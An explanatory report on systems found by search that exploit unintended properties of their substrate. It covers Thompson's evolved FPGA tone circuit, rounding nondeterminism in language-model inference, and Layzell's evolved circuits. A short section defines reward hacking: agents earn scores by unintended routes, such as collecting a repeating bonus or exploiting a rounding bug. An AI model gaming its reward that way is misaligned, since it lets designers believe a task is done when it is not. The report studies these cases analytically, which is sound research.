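# Explaining learned systems that exploit unintended properties of their hardware or software

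## What is an unintended dependence on the substrate?

Engineers design some systems and find others by search. In a search, a program (the optimiser) produces candidates, tests and scores each one, and makes new candidates from those that scored well. Artificial evolution of electronic circuits works this way, as does the training of neural networks and AI agents, though the mathematics differs. People write the scoring rule but not the mechanism by which the winning candidate earns its score, and occasionally that mechanism depends on a property of the chip, the arithmetic, the simulator or the test program that no designer meant it to use.

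The substrate is whatever carries out a computation beneath the level at which people describe it. For a circuit drawn as logic gates, that means the transistors and the silicon around them. For a neural network, it means the number format, the software libraries and the processor. For an agent that learns in a simulated world, it includes the simulator's code. The design-level description uses the designers' own terms, such as gates and wires or layers and weights, and leaves out every substrate property they assume doesn't matter. Sometimes one of those properties does matter. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell two audio tones apart, and it worked less well on a second, nominally identical chip.

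### Where the score comes from

*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains why evolved hardware is prone to depend on its substrate in unintended ways. The paper concerns intrinsic evolution, in which each candidate circuit is built in physical electronics and scored on how it behaves. A conventional designer instead works on an abstract model, which makes the work manageable by ignoring parts of reality. The designer then has to make sure that the ignored parts can't influence how the finished circuit behaves. Intrinsic evolution doesn't use such a model, so it doesn't need this restriction, and the circuits it produces can depend on properties a designer would exclude.

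Let F(D) be the score that a design D gets on the real machine, and M(D) the score that the designer's model predicts for it. Someone comparing designs on paper chooses by M, while the optimiser chooses by F. Where the two differ, selection favours candidates that do better on the real machine than the model predicts over those that do worse. This needs no foresight, because a random change that happens to introduce a helpful physical effect raises the score and is therefore copied more often.

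The argument is clearest for evolution, which uses only the score. Ordinary neural network training also follows a slope calculated from the network's mathematical description, so an effect outside that description influences training less directly. The argument also holds for a simulator, but there the "real machine" is the simulator's code as it actually runs, including its bugs, rather than the physics its developers wanted it to imitate.

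### The rules that make a chip digital

The clearest example of a model that involves a trade-off is the digital abstraction, which treats transistors as pure 0/1 logic. A wire carries a voltage, which can take any value in a range. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) shows what goes wrong if engineers use that whole range to carry information. A real block meant to copy its input voltage V outputs V plus some small error, which is also a valid signal. The next block can't detect the error, so it passes it on and adds its own, and the result gets worse as the chain gets longer.

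The remedy is to use only two values and leave a gap between them. A voltage at or below a threshold V_L counts as 0, a voltage at or above a higher threshold V_H counts as 1, and the range in between is a forbidden zone where no particular behaviour can be relied on. Each component must satisfy four conditions, known in the course as the static discipline. It reads its inputs by this convention, produces outputs by the same convention, comes with a table that gives the output for every combination of inputs, and has a stated maximum delay before the output is valid. Designers also hold outputs to tighter limits than inputs, so that a little noise on the wire does no harm.

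Every input must also connect to a system input, to exactly one output of another component, or to a constant 0 or 1, and the wiring may contain no loops. If the components obey the static discipline and the wiring obeys these rules, the whole circuit obeys the discipline, whatever its size. Circuits with memory need loops, so designers add timing control, usually a global clock. According to Thompson and colleagues, the clock keeps the brief moments when transistors are switching from affecting the circuit's overall behaviour.

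The 0/1 description is therefore guaranteed only for circuits that follow the rules. A search that can wire gates into loops, with no clock, mostly produces circuits that break them. One can still draw the gate diagram of such a circuit, but the diagram is no longer enough to predict what the circuit will do. MIT OpenCourseWare lists the usual sources of voltage noise as coupling between neighbouring conductors, small manufacturing differences between devices, heat, and outside electromagnetic fields. Designers treat these effects as nuisances, but an unconstrained search can use any of them that is steady enough during the trials as part of the circuit.

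### A working definition

Let D stand for everything in the design-level description, and let s stand for the state of the substrate: which copy of the chip, at what temperature, with which number format, under which version of the library. Write B(D, s) for the behaviour that results. The specification treats many substrate states as equivalent. A chip manufacturer, for instance, undertakes that every chip of a given model will perform the same logic anywhere within a stated temperature range. A design has an unintended dependence on the substrate when there are two states, s and s′, that the specification treats as equivalent and yet

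B(D, s) ≠ B(D, s′).

A dependence is unintended only if the specification treats the substrate states involved as equivalent. Every program depends on the machine having power, but that dependence doesn't count, because no specification treats "on" and "off" as equivalent. Rewriting the specification can therefore change whether a dependence is unintended. If the maker of a circuit adds "only on this chip, at 20 °C" to the specification, the circuit's dependence on that chip and temperature becomes a stated condition of use, although the circuit itself hasn't changed. Since real behaviour varies a little from run to run, ≠ has to mean a difference larger than the variation between repeated trials in the same state.

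Exploitation requires more than dependence. Suppose the search scored its candidates in state s₀. A design exploits a property of s₀ if the property raised the design's score and the search kept the design, or the part of it that uses the property, for that reason. An experimenter can test the first condition by removing the property while holding the design fixed and seeing whether the score drops. The second condition concerns the history of the search and is harder to establish than it looks.

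Thompson and colleagues discuss how evolving populations drift through mutations that leave the score unchanged. A circuit could come to rely on the exact delay of one gate through such a mutation. It would then fail if the delay changed, even though relying on the delay had never improved its score. This circuit would pass the first check but would not be a case of exploitation. Distinguishing it from a case of exploitation requires the circuit's ancestors, or other evidence of whether the score changed when the dependence first appeared.

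### Rounding, and dependence that earns nothing

Dependence without exploitation is common, and the best current example comes from arithmetic. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100,000,000 that leaves the available numbers 8 apart, and the order of an addition starts to matter:

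(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

The two lines are equal in ordinary algebra. In the second line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999, but the format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to the nearest one it can, −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost.

A language model does an enormous number of sums like these. At each step it calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Each score comes from a long series of additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits among many parallel units. How the GPU groups the additions can vary with the number of requests it handles together (the batch size) and with the software routine in use. The resulting differences usually amount to a few units in the last digit, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), and the top-scoring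 token normally stays the same. But if the top two scores are nearly equal, a difference of that size can reverse their order. The model then writes a different token, and since each later token depends on the ones before, the rest of the text can be completely different.

This happens even under greedy decoding, or "temperature zero", where the program always takes the top-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that the same prompt can yield different tokens when processed alone than when processed in a batch, and attributes this to the order of summation, not randomness. It also cites evidence that the effect is large enough to undermine benchmark evaluations that ignore it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy decoding didn't give reproducible output across twelve combinations of GPU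 type, number of GPUs and batch size, though the variation was close to zero with 32-bit numbers. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, varied more than the others, roughly as one would expect if each additional token is another chance of a near-tie.

This is a clear dependence by the definition above, because the weights and the prompt are the same but the behaviour changes with the batch size, which a user would regard as irrelevant. Nothing in these results suggests that it is exploitation. Evidence of exploitation would have to show that the rounding raised the model's score during training and that training preserved the effect for that reason.

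### Faults, shortcuts and reward hacking

A random hardware fault, such as a memory cell stuck at 0 or a bit flipped by a stray particle, also changes behaviour without changing the design. If the fault occurs after the search has finished, though, the search can't have relied on it. Evolution may even make circuits more tolerant of some faults. Thompson and colleagues argue that an evolving population tends to settle where most single mutations do little damage, so if a mutation has the same effect on the circuit as a certain kind of fault, evolved circuits should tolerate that fault better than other circuits do. For some settings of their model, evolved individuals were on average 10% less sensitive to single mutations than equivalent ones found by exhaustive search. A defect that was present in every trial, however, belongs to s₀, and evolution can use it like any other property of the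 chip.

Shortcut learning also relies on something a system's makers didn't intend, but the unintended cue is in the data. A network trained to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays might learn to read the hospital's stamp in the corner, because one hospital sent in more of the sick patients and reading the stamp raised the score. The network would still read the stamp on a different computer, but the shortcut would stop working if the stamp were cropped out. When a system depends on its substrate, its behaviour can change with the machine even if every input stays the same.

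Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. It overlaps with substrate exploitation, but each can occur without the other. An agent that earns points in a game by circling endlessly to collect the same bonus is only reward hacking, because it stays within the rules of the game as written and the trick would work on any faithful copy. If the agent gets its points from a rounding error in the game's physics code, it is doing both. The evolved tone circuit is harder to classify. It might fit the literal definition of reward hacking, since nobody planned the route. But people who complain of reward hacking usually mean that the score went up without the job getting done, and the tone circuit did its job on the chip where it evolved.

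### Levels of description, and a wider use of the word

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information, using a cash register as one example. The computational level is what the register works out, namely sums. The algorithmic level is how it does so, including its notation for numbers and its procedure, such as adding from the right and carrying. The implementation level is the physical thing that carries out the procedure, such as gears or transistors. People often study one level and leave the others for later, which is reasonable unless details of a lower level affect the levels above, as they do when a system has an unintended dependence on its substrate.

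The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three stances for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it works as designed, so we can know that an alarm clock will ring at seven without opening the case. In the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals and ask what would be rational for it to do, as people do when playing against a chess computer. On Dennett's account, the design stance fails when the thing malfunctions, and we then need the physical stance to find out why. Substrate exploitation doesn't quite fit this account, because the thing is working, sometimes very well, and we need the physical stance to explain its success.

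Some recent writing on AI safety uses the word "substrate" more broadly. In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), listed among the research group Groundless' work and presented in an early version in 2025, Matt Farr and colleagues define a substrate as "the (programmable) environment in which a system is implemented", and more casually as the layer one doesn't have to think about. A formal version from the same project gives a substrate four parts: the expressions it accepts, a rule that assigns a behaviour to each expression, its resources (time, memory, numerical precision), and an interface that determines how much of the behaviour an observer can see.

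In Marr's terms, their substrate includes the algorithmic level as well as the implementation level. If a language model's task is to predict the next token, then the transformer, the standard arrangement of layers in such models, counts as substrate. This definition suits their argument that safety research relies too heavily on the internal structure of AI systems staying the same. This report uses the term more narrowly. If the algorithm were part of s, replacing one algorithm with another would count as a change of substrate, and comparing B(D, s) with B(D, s′) would no longer isolate what the designers left out of their description.

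Even the narrow use has borderline cases. When engineers compress a model by storing its weights as 4-bit integers, they change the number format, which is part of the substrate, but they also change the values of the weights, which are part of the design. Whether the compressed model is the same D in a new s depends on whether its specification treats the two versions as the same model.

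## How did Thompson's evolved circuit tell two tones apart?

Adrian Thompson's tone circuit works by timing the pulses of the incoming signal. During a pulse, none of the circuit's logic gates switch, but something in the silicon slowly changes. When the pulse ends, some of the gates begin to oscillate, and how they start depends on how long the pulse was. Within 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the rest of the circuit turns that difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell, both at the University of Sussex, later worked out most of this, but they couldn't identify what changes during the pulse.

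### The chip and the task

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first experiment to evolve the settings of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) directly on the chip. An FPGA becomes a different circuit whenever a computer loads new settings into its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four nearest neighbours and contains a function unit, which can compute any logical function of two inputs (AND, for example) or act as a multiplexer, a switch that uses one input to select which of two others to pass on. Each of the cell's four outputs carries either the function unit's result or a signal arriving from another side. A cell can therefore do a calculation and also pass on an unrelated signal.

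The settings for the 100 cells take up 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell. All the internal connections run in one direction, so no combination of settings can join two outputs and damage the chip. Thompson's program could therefore load any string of 1,800 bits without first checking whether it made a sensible circuit.

The circuit had one input and one output. The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at about 1 kHz or about 10 kHz. Ideally, the output would settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting ticks while the input stays high. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work, because they take a predictable time to charge. Thompson supplied neither, so the circuit had to rely on cells that respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone takes a millisecond,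 at least 200,000 times as long. He reports that many people thought it couldn't be done.

### The score

For each candidate, the computer reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in a random order that changed every time. An analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading iₜ for the output during tone number t. Thompson's fitness formula compares the readings for the two frequencies:

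fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the five 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the five 10 kHz tones) |

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a circuit earned the same score whether its output went high for the slow tone or the fast one. The formula also gave a little credit to a circuit whose output was high slightly more often during one tone than the other, because evolution needs small improvements to build on. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed.

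The constants k₁ and k₂ correct a measurement error that gave useless circuits a positive score. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output has a high output half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and with both constants set to 1, these circuits scored just enough for the search to get stuck on them. The first unintended property to raise a score in this experiment was therefore in the measuring equipment, not the chip. Thompson measured the discrepancy and set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, a difference of about 0.7%, which brought these circuits' scores down to zero.

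The search was fairly conventional and started from 50 random strings. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. On average, the top-ranked string had twice as many offspring as the middle one. In 70% of cases, a child took the first part of its string from one parent and the rest from another, and each child had 2.7 mutations on average. Testing a candidate on ten half-second tones takes five seconds, so testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations would take about two weeks. The whole run took two to three weeks.

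### Five thousand generations

In the random starting population, the best circuit output a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and it scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit copied its input, but with a very fast ripple on the high parts of the wave. The ripple was faster than the chip can switch between logic levels, so the voltage only wobbled slightly below its normal high value. By generation 650, the output stayed mostly high during the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the output was almost perfectly steady during the 1 kHz tone.

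Later generations lost that neat response. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one, with very odd waveforms, and the circuits improved from there. Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer. The gates weren't doing logic. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output normally goes straight to high or low. In loops without a clock, the same transistors can produce intermediate voltages that change at any moment.

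By generation 2,800 the output had reversed, to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only remaining fault was some rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. The output looked perfect on the oscilloscope by generation 3,500, though rare spikes persisted until around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took that generation's best circuit as the final one. When the input switched between tones, its output moved cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

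In *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, Harvey and Thompson (1996) found that members of the population had become genetically very similar, yet as a group they still moved a long way through the space of possible strings. They suggest that mutations with no effect on the score may have been crucial to this movement. If so, some of the final circuit's features may have arrived by drift.

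### Clamping and the grey cells

To find out which cells the circuit used to tell the tones apart, Thompson first traced every path of wires and function units that could lead to the output and removed everything else. He kept inputs that a function unit's logic ignored, because it wasn't known how function units in unclocked loops really behave. About half of the cells remained.

A cell can have a path to the output and still contribute nothing, so Thompson then clamped cells, fixing their outputs at constant values to see whether the circuit's behaviour changed. A program clamped a randomly chosen cell to 0 or 1 and measured the fitness again. If the fitness had dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another, gradually building up the largest set of cells it could clamp together without lowering the fitness.

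Testing components one by one can miss small effects that add up. Clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner made no detectable difference, even in longer tests than evolution had used, but the circuit performed quite noticeably worse once the program had clamped them all. Thompson checked these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a new clamp had caused an occasional spike.

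He was left with a working circuit of 32 cells. On his diagram he shaded some cells grey because clamping them made the circuit worse, even though he had already excluded them for having no connected path to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either stray pulses in the output or a slight delay before the output changed. In a grey cell in the bottom right, holding the result of the function unit constant severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbouring cell received that result. Two signals that the circuit did use passed through the same cell.

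Thompson inferred that the grey cells must influence the rest of the circuit by some means other than the normal wiring between cells, probably by interacting with the components immediately beside them. He suggested that this could happen through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but didn't choose between the two.

### Other temperatures, and another part of the chip

During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31.2 ± 5 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies at or above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for frequencies at or below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output pulsed, spending more time low as the frequency fell. The test tones were actually at 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, so both were well inside the steady ranges.

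Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The whole response shifted towards higher frequencies when the chip was heated and lower ones when it was cooled. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone was still correct, but the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the population had experienced during evolution. This didn't surprise Thompson, since the circuit's only time reference is the natural behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delay vary with temperature.

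He also loaded the final population into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had performed best in the old region lost about 7% of its fitness. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness, and after 100 more generations in the new region, the population recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this population back to the original region, its best circuit again did worse, but a different one worked perfectly.

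The first move changed the substrate but not the design, so the 7% loss came from the circuit's dependence on its substrate. That dependence was fairly mild, since the small genetic differences within a single population were enough to make up for whatever differed between the two patches of silicon. Encouraged by this result, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, each at a different temperature.

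### Tactics for analysing a circuit that nobody designed

Engineers usually explain a circuit by dividing it into parts with separate jobs. That works for designed circuits, because people design them that way, but an evolved circuit may not have such parts. Watching the input and output in normal use doesn't help much either, since a successful circuit's outward behaviour mostly reflects the task. An analyst has to look inside the circuit or test it in conditions it didn't evolve for. Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, set out eight tactics for doing this and applied many of them to the tone circuit.

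The most direct method is to probe internal signals and interfere with the circuit, for instance by changing the input, temperature or supply voltage, replacing parts, or injecting external signals. This is awkward on an FPGA. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, had already noted that test equipment can reach only a small region of such a chip, and routing an internal signal out to a pin can disturb the circuit or even stop it from working. Mathematical analysis gives more rigorous and general results, and can sometimes be applied to part of a circuit when the whole is intractable. Simulation is quick and easy to vary. If a simulation fails to reproduce the behaviour, the failure helps show how far the circuit depends on hardware details that the simulation leaves out. Rebuilding the circuit from separate components can also help show this dependence, and it makes the internal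 signals easy to reach.

An analyst can also detect activity without probing any signal. In this type of chip, power consumption is related to how fast the internal voltages change, so a circuit at rest draws very little. Rapid switching also gives off radio waves, which a tuned receiver can sometimes pick up. An evolved circuit's ancestor may show the mechanism more plainly than the final circuit, because evolution hasn't yet refined it to fit the task. Comparing several slightly different successful circuits from one population can also reveal the basic mechanism they share.

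### What happens during a pulse

Thompson and Layzell first assumed that every cell was behaving as an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this was doubtful. This let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram in three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contains several loops with no clock to control them, which breaks the digital design rules. But in many of its gates, one input can determine the output on its own. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 regardless of the other input.

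Whenever the circuit's input is high, a cascade of these gates cuts every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those parts settle at fixed values, which they hold until the input goes low. While the input is high, parts A and B behave as digital logic, and the logic diagram describes them reasonably well.

Part C, which produces the circuit's output, is a loop built around a multiplexer. While part B is static, the multiplexer selects its own output, which returns after about 9 nanoseconds with the same value because it has been inverted an even number of times. A loop like this can oscillate for a time, but its most stable behaviour is to hold a constant 0 or 1. According to the logic diagram, this loop was the only part of the circuit that could still be active during a pulse.

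So they watched the output closely. It changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit also responded correctly to single pulses, although evolution had never tested it on them. A short pulse switched the output from low to high, further short pulses left it high, and one long pulse switched it back to low. The length of the gaps between pulses didn't matter, as long as each gap lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. After a pulse ended, the output oscillated briefly, reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds, and then stayed steady until the next pulse ended.

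A pulse is half a cycle, so it lasts 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. (The online text of the article gives both figures in milliseconds, which can't be right because a whole cycle at 1 kHz lasts only one millisecond.) Parts A and B came to rest in the first 20 nanoseconds, which is 1/2,500 of the shorter pulse, and Part C was also at rest. Yet the output 200 nanoseconds after the pulse depended on how long the pulse had been.

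### The search for hidden activity

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. They measured the power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. They saw no activity during a pulse.

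They still worried that glitches, signals too brief to reach an external pin, might be circulating inside the chip and acting as a timer. To check, they used two of the FPGA's own cells to design a detector that should respond to any glitch strong enough to circulate for tens of microseconds. It detected nothing in any of the loops during a pulse.

Next they simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a standard program for modelling electronics, and tried many time delays and parasitic capacitances (the unplanned storage of charge between conductors that lie close together). The simulation confirmed that the circuit comes to rest within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, but the simulated circuit never told the tones apart. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates and matching the relative delays. That version didn't work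 either, and it also showed no activity during a pulse.

These two failures don't prove that the original relies on something special in the FPGA, because the copies may just have been inaccurate. They are stronger evidence when combined with the other measurements. The gates in the copies came to rest as quickly as those on the chip, and the copies lacked only the effect that the measurements had failed to find in the gates' activity.

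### The first ancestor that could tell the tones apart

Thompson and Layzell then went back through the evolutionary record to the first circuit that responded to the input frequency. Its output was steadily low during a pulse. Afterwards, the output settled into a stable, long-lasting oscillation at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. The circuit's immediate predecessor also oscillated, but always at the lower frequency.

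The logic diagrams of these two circuits are identical. The mutations that separate them made changes such as switching the source of an input that a function unit's logic ignored. This has no effect on the logic, but in the silicon it connects the unit to a different signal. Since the mutations hadn't altered how the chip implemented any of the loops, Thompson and Layzell took this as further evidence against circulating glitches.

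The ancestor also provides the historical evidence needed to tell whether the circuit exploited the hardware or only came to depend on it. The ability to tell the tones apart first appeared with a change that the logic diagram doesn't show, and the final circuit still has the same kind of two-way oscillation inside part A. Thompson and Layzell describe the ancestor's behaviour but not its score, so we can only infer that selection favoured the change because of this ability. The inference is fairly safe because the score measured only discrimination.

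### What they could and couldn't explain

In Thompson and Layzell's account, the pulse holds part A of the final circuit in a fixed logic state. When the input falls, A is free to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ with the length of the pulse. Signals from A travel to parts B and C, which convert that difference into a high or low value. The loop in C then holds that value until the next pulse stops the rest of the circuit oscillating. Thompson and Layzell successfully modelled the roles of B and C in simulation and found that the delays on the connections from A were crucial.

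Those delays also explain why the grey cells matter. Every grey cell is either part of the path of these signals or next to it, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The cells fine-tune the timing of a few sensitive signals, though this doesn't show how clamping one of them physically alters a delay in its neighbour.

They couldn't explain how part A starts differently after a long pulse than after a short one. They ruled out any activity of the gates, including brief glitches and slow beats between fast oscillations. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers for a time between 0 and 1, and the gradual warming of the chip by its own current. They guessed that a parasitic capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but said they couldn't be sure.

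The temperature measurements from 1996 fit this guess quite well. Between 31.2 and 43.0 °C, the lowest frequency that gave a steady high output rose from 4.5 kHz to more than 10.4 kHz, so on the hot chip a pulse had to be less than half as long to count reliably as short. Ordinary gate delays change much less over 12 degrees, and they usually get longer with heat, which would have moved the response the other way. The leakage currents that drain stored charge in silicon, however, roughly double with every 10 °C. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show where in the chip the charge would be.

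### Why the reset makes long-term failure unlikely

Evolution tested each candidate for only five seconds at a time, and Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether such a circuit would stay reliable for much longer. They saw that conditions could change, through heat, noise or the ageing of the chip, and that the circuit's own dynamics could also cause trouble. Even a simple system with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to a different mode of behaviour with no outside cause, which a five-second test would almost certainly miss.

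A circuit can go wrong in the second way only if something carries over from each cycle to the next, so that small differences can build up. Almost nothing carries over in the tone circuit's gates. Every time the input goes high, parts A and B return to the same fixed logic state within 20 nanoseconds, whatever they were doing before. With the 1 kHz tone, this happens about a thousand times a second. Part C is also static, except that it can keep its last output value. Thompson and Layzell could therefore judge long-term misbehaviour of this kind "highly unlikely" without knowing what the timing effect was.

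The argument has one gap. Whatever measures the pulse must survive the reset, because it still affects part A after the gates have spent the whole pulse at fixed values. If it could also build up over many pulses, resetting the gates wouldn't clear it. The single-pulse tests suggest that it doesn't build up, at least over short periods, since one long pulse was enough to switch the output after a series of short ones. The reset also doesn't protect against the first danger, that a hotter chip or aging transistors could shift the frequencies at which the circuit changes its answer.

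### Errors in later retellings

The experiment became famous, and some details changed as people retold the story. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out that researchers mostly pass on such stories by word of mouth, which is prone to error, so they collected first-hand accounts of other cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

The most common error concerns the grey cells. In 1996 Thompson thought two mechanisms were possible, one of which was electromagnetic coupling. The later analysis explained the cells' effect in terms of delays without confirming either mechanism. An early summary in Science Frontiers (1998) kept his "perhaps" and gave the correct number of cells, 32. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gave the number as 37 and called magnetic effects the "most likely" explanation. It also claims that disabling any one of five disconnected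 cells destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart, but Thompson found that clamping those in the top-left corner had only a small effect. Hackaday's *On Not Designing Circuits with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) added "quantum weirdness", though neither of Thompson's two papers on the circuit suggests anything of the kind.

The idea that nobody understands the circuit is out of date. The journalist Clive Davidson reported in *Creatures from Primordial Silicon* that Thompson didn't know how his circuit worked, which was true before Thompson and Layzell analysed it. Davidson describes a version that responds to the spoken words "go" and "stop", whereas the circuit in the 1996 paper tells two tones apart.

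The circuit worked perfectly over a range of 10 °C, though people sometimes say that it worked only at one exact temperature and only on one chip. At 23.5 and 43.0 °C, its errors were brief pulses during one of the two tones. The frequencies that separate "low" from "high" shift gradually as the chip warms or cools, whereas an ordinary digital circuit usually behaves identically until it nears its thermal limits and then fails abruptly. The evolved circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model, but Thompson and Layzell don't say that it stopped working.

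## What else have evolved circuits made use of?

Other evolved circuits have relied on the resistance of their own switches, the order in which a computer loaded their settings, radio waves from PCs in the room, and the oscilloscope the experimenter was using to watch them. Most of these cases come from Thompson's colleague Paul Layzell, who built his own test board. His results suggest that when a search scores real behaviour, the substrate includes anything that stays steady during the trials, even the laboratory and the measuring instruments. He and his colleagues explained some of the cases thoroughly but could only guess at how others worked.

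### A NOT gate that needed an oscilloscope

Layzell's board, the evolvable motherboard, is a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches with sockets for plug-in components such as transistors. The evolved bits determine which switches are on, and so how the components connect. Unlike on an FPGA, the experimenter can probe any wire between components. The switches are meant to act as wiring, but each has a resistance of about 50 ohms and, as a semiconductor device, other electrical properties too.

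Layzell began with a NOT gate, which should give a high output for a low input and vice versa. The computer applied 50 inputs of each kind in random order, added up the output voltages for the low inputs and subtracted those for the high inputs. On a 2.8-volt supply, a perfect gate would score 140,000.

Layzell started one run with a poor gate of his own design, which scored 32,000. After 470 generations the best score was 97,000, but the circuit was still essentially the same single transistor. The search had improved it mainly by connecting the transistor to the 0-volt line through every spare path on the board. Together, these parallel paths had a lower resistance than any one of them, which let the output voltage swing further. Layzell already knew the resistance of the switches, so he could explain the improvement with Ohm's law alone.

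Another run started from random circuits. It took about 2,000 generations to find one that reliably did better than a constant output, and only about 50 more to reach a nearly perfect gate, with a score of around 133,000. Judging by its circuit diagram, this gate shouldn't have worked, because it had no connection to the 0-volt line. The current was flowing to 0 volts through the oscilloscope, an instrument that displays how a voltage changes over time. An oscilloscope's input has a high resistance, 10 megaohms in this case, so that it disturbs the circuit as little as possible. At 2.8 volts it lets through at most 0.28 microamps, which was enough for the gate.

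When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. When he swapped the transistor board for others, the score hardly changed, so the gate wasn't relying on peculiarities of its own transistors. Jon Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit also worked in a simulation with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, which showed that it needed only the oscilloscope's resistance. That makes this the best-explained of the odder cases. We still don't know whether the gate's first working ancestor relied on the oscilloscope, or whether a later one came to rely on it after losing an ordinary connection to 0 volts.

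Layzell evolved a gate that didn't need the oscilloscope when he made ten transistors available and encoded the connections differently. This gate used eight of the transistors and failed if he unplugged any one of them. But whichever transistor he removed, at least one of the 50 circuits in the same population still scored more than 75% of the maximum. Thompson had seen something similar when he moved his population to a new part of the chip and a different member worked best there.

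### Oscillators without capacitors

Layzell then tried to evolve an oscillator that would produce a steady 25 kHz wave from ten transistors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need a larger capacitor or resistor, and large capacitors are hard to make on a chip. Thompson's tone circuit had suggested that evolution could find a way to use some stray property of the hardware for timing instead.

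Loops of logic gates oscillate readily, but a network of transistors does so only under precise conditions that are very unlikely to arise by chance. Preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore gave credit for the size of the output signal as well, even if the signal was just noise, so that the search had something to build on. The score was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

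fitness = a, otherwise

Here a is the output's average amplitude, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right, and the ratio f_min / f_max is 1 only if the frequency doesn't change. The 20 readings were 100 microseconds apart, so the measurement took 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

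Layzell had guarded against two ways a circuit might score well without oscillating at 25 kHz. One was mains hum, the 50 Hz signal that British power wiring spreads through a building. The 60 Hz limit ensured that hum earned no credit for frequency. The other was aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because an instrument samples it too rarely. An instrument that takes 100 readings a second, for instance, gets the same readings from a 110 Hz wave as from a 10 Hz wave. Layzell prevented this by using a separate circuit to convert the frequency to a voltage, which the computer then sampled.

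The Bell Labs paper *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes oscillators evolved on FPGAs that met their targets by aliasing. They oscillated at a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the target frequency, so the measurement matched the target even though the actual frequency was wrong. The frequencies also varied with temperature and from chip to chip.

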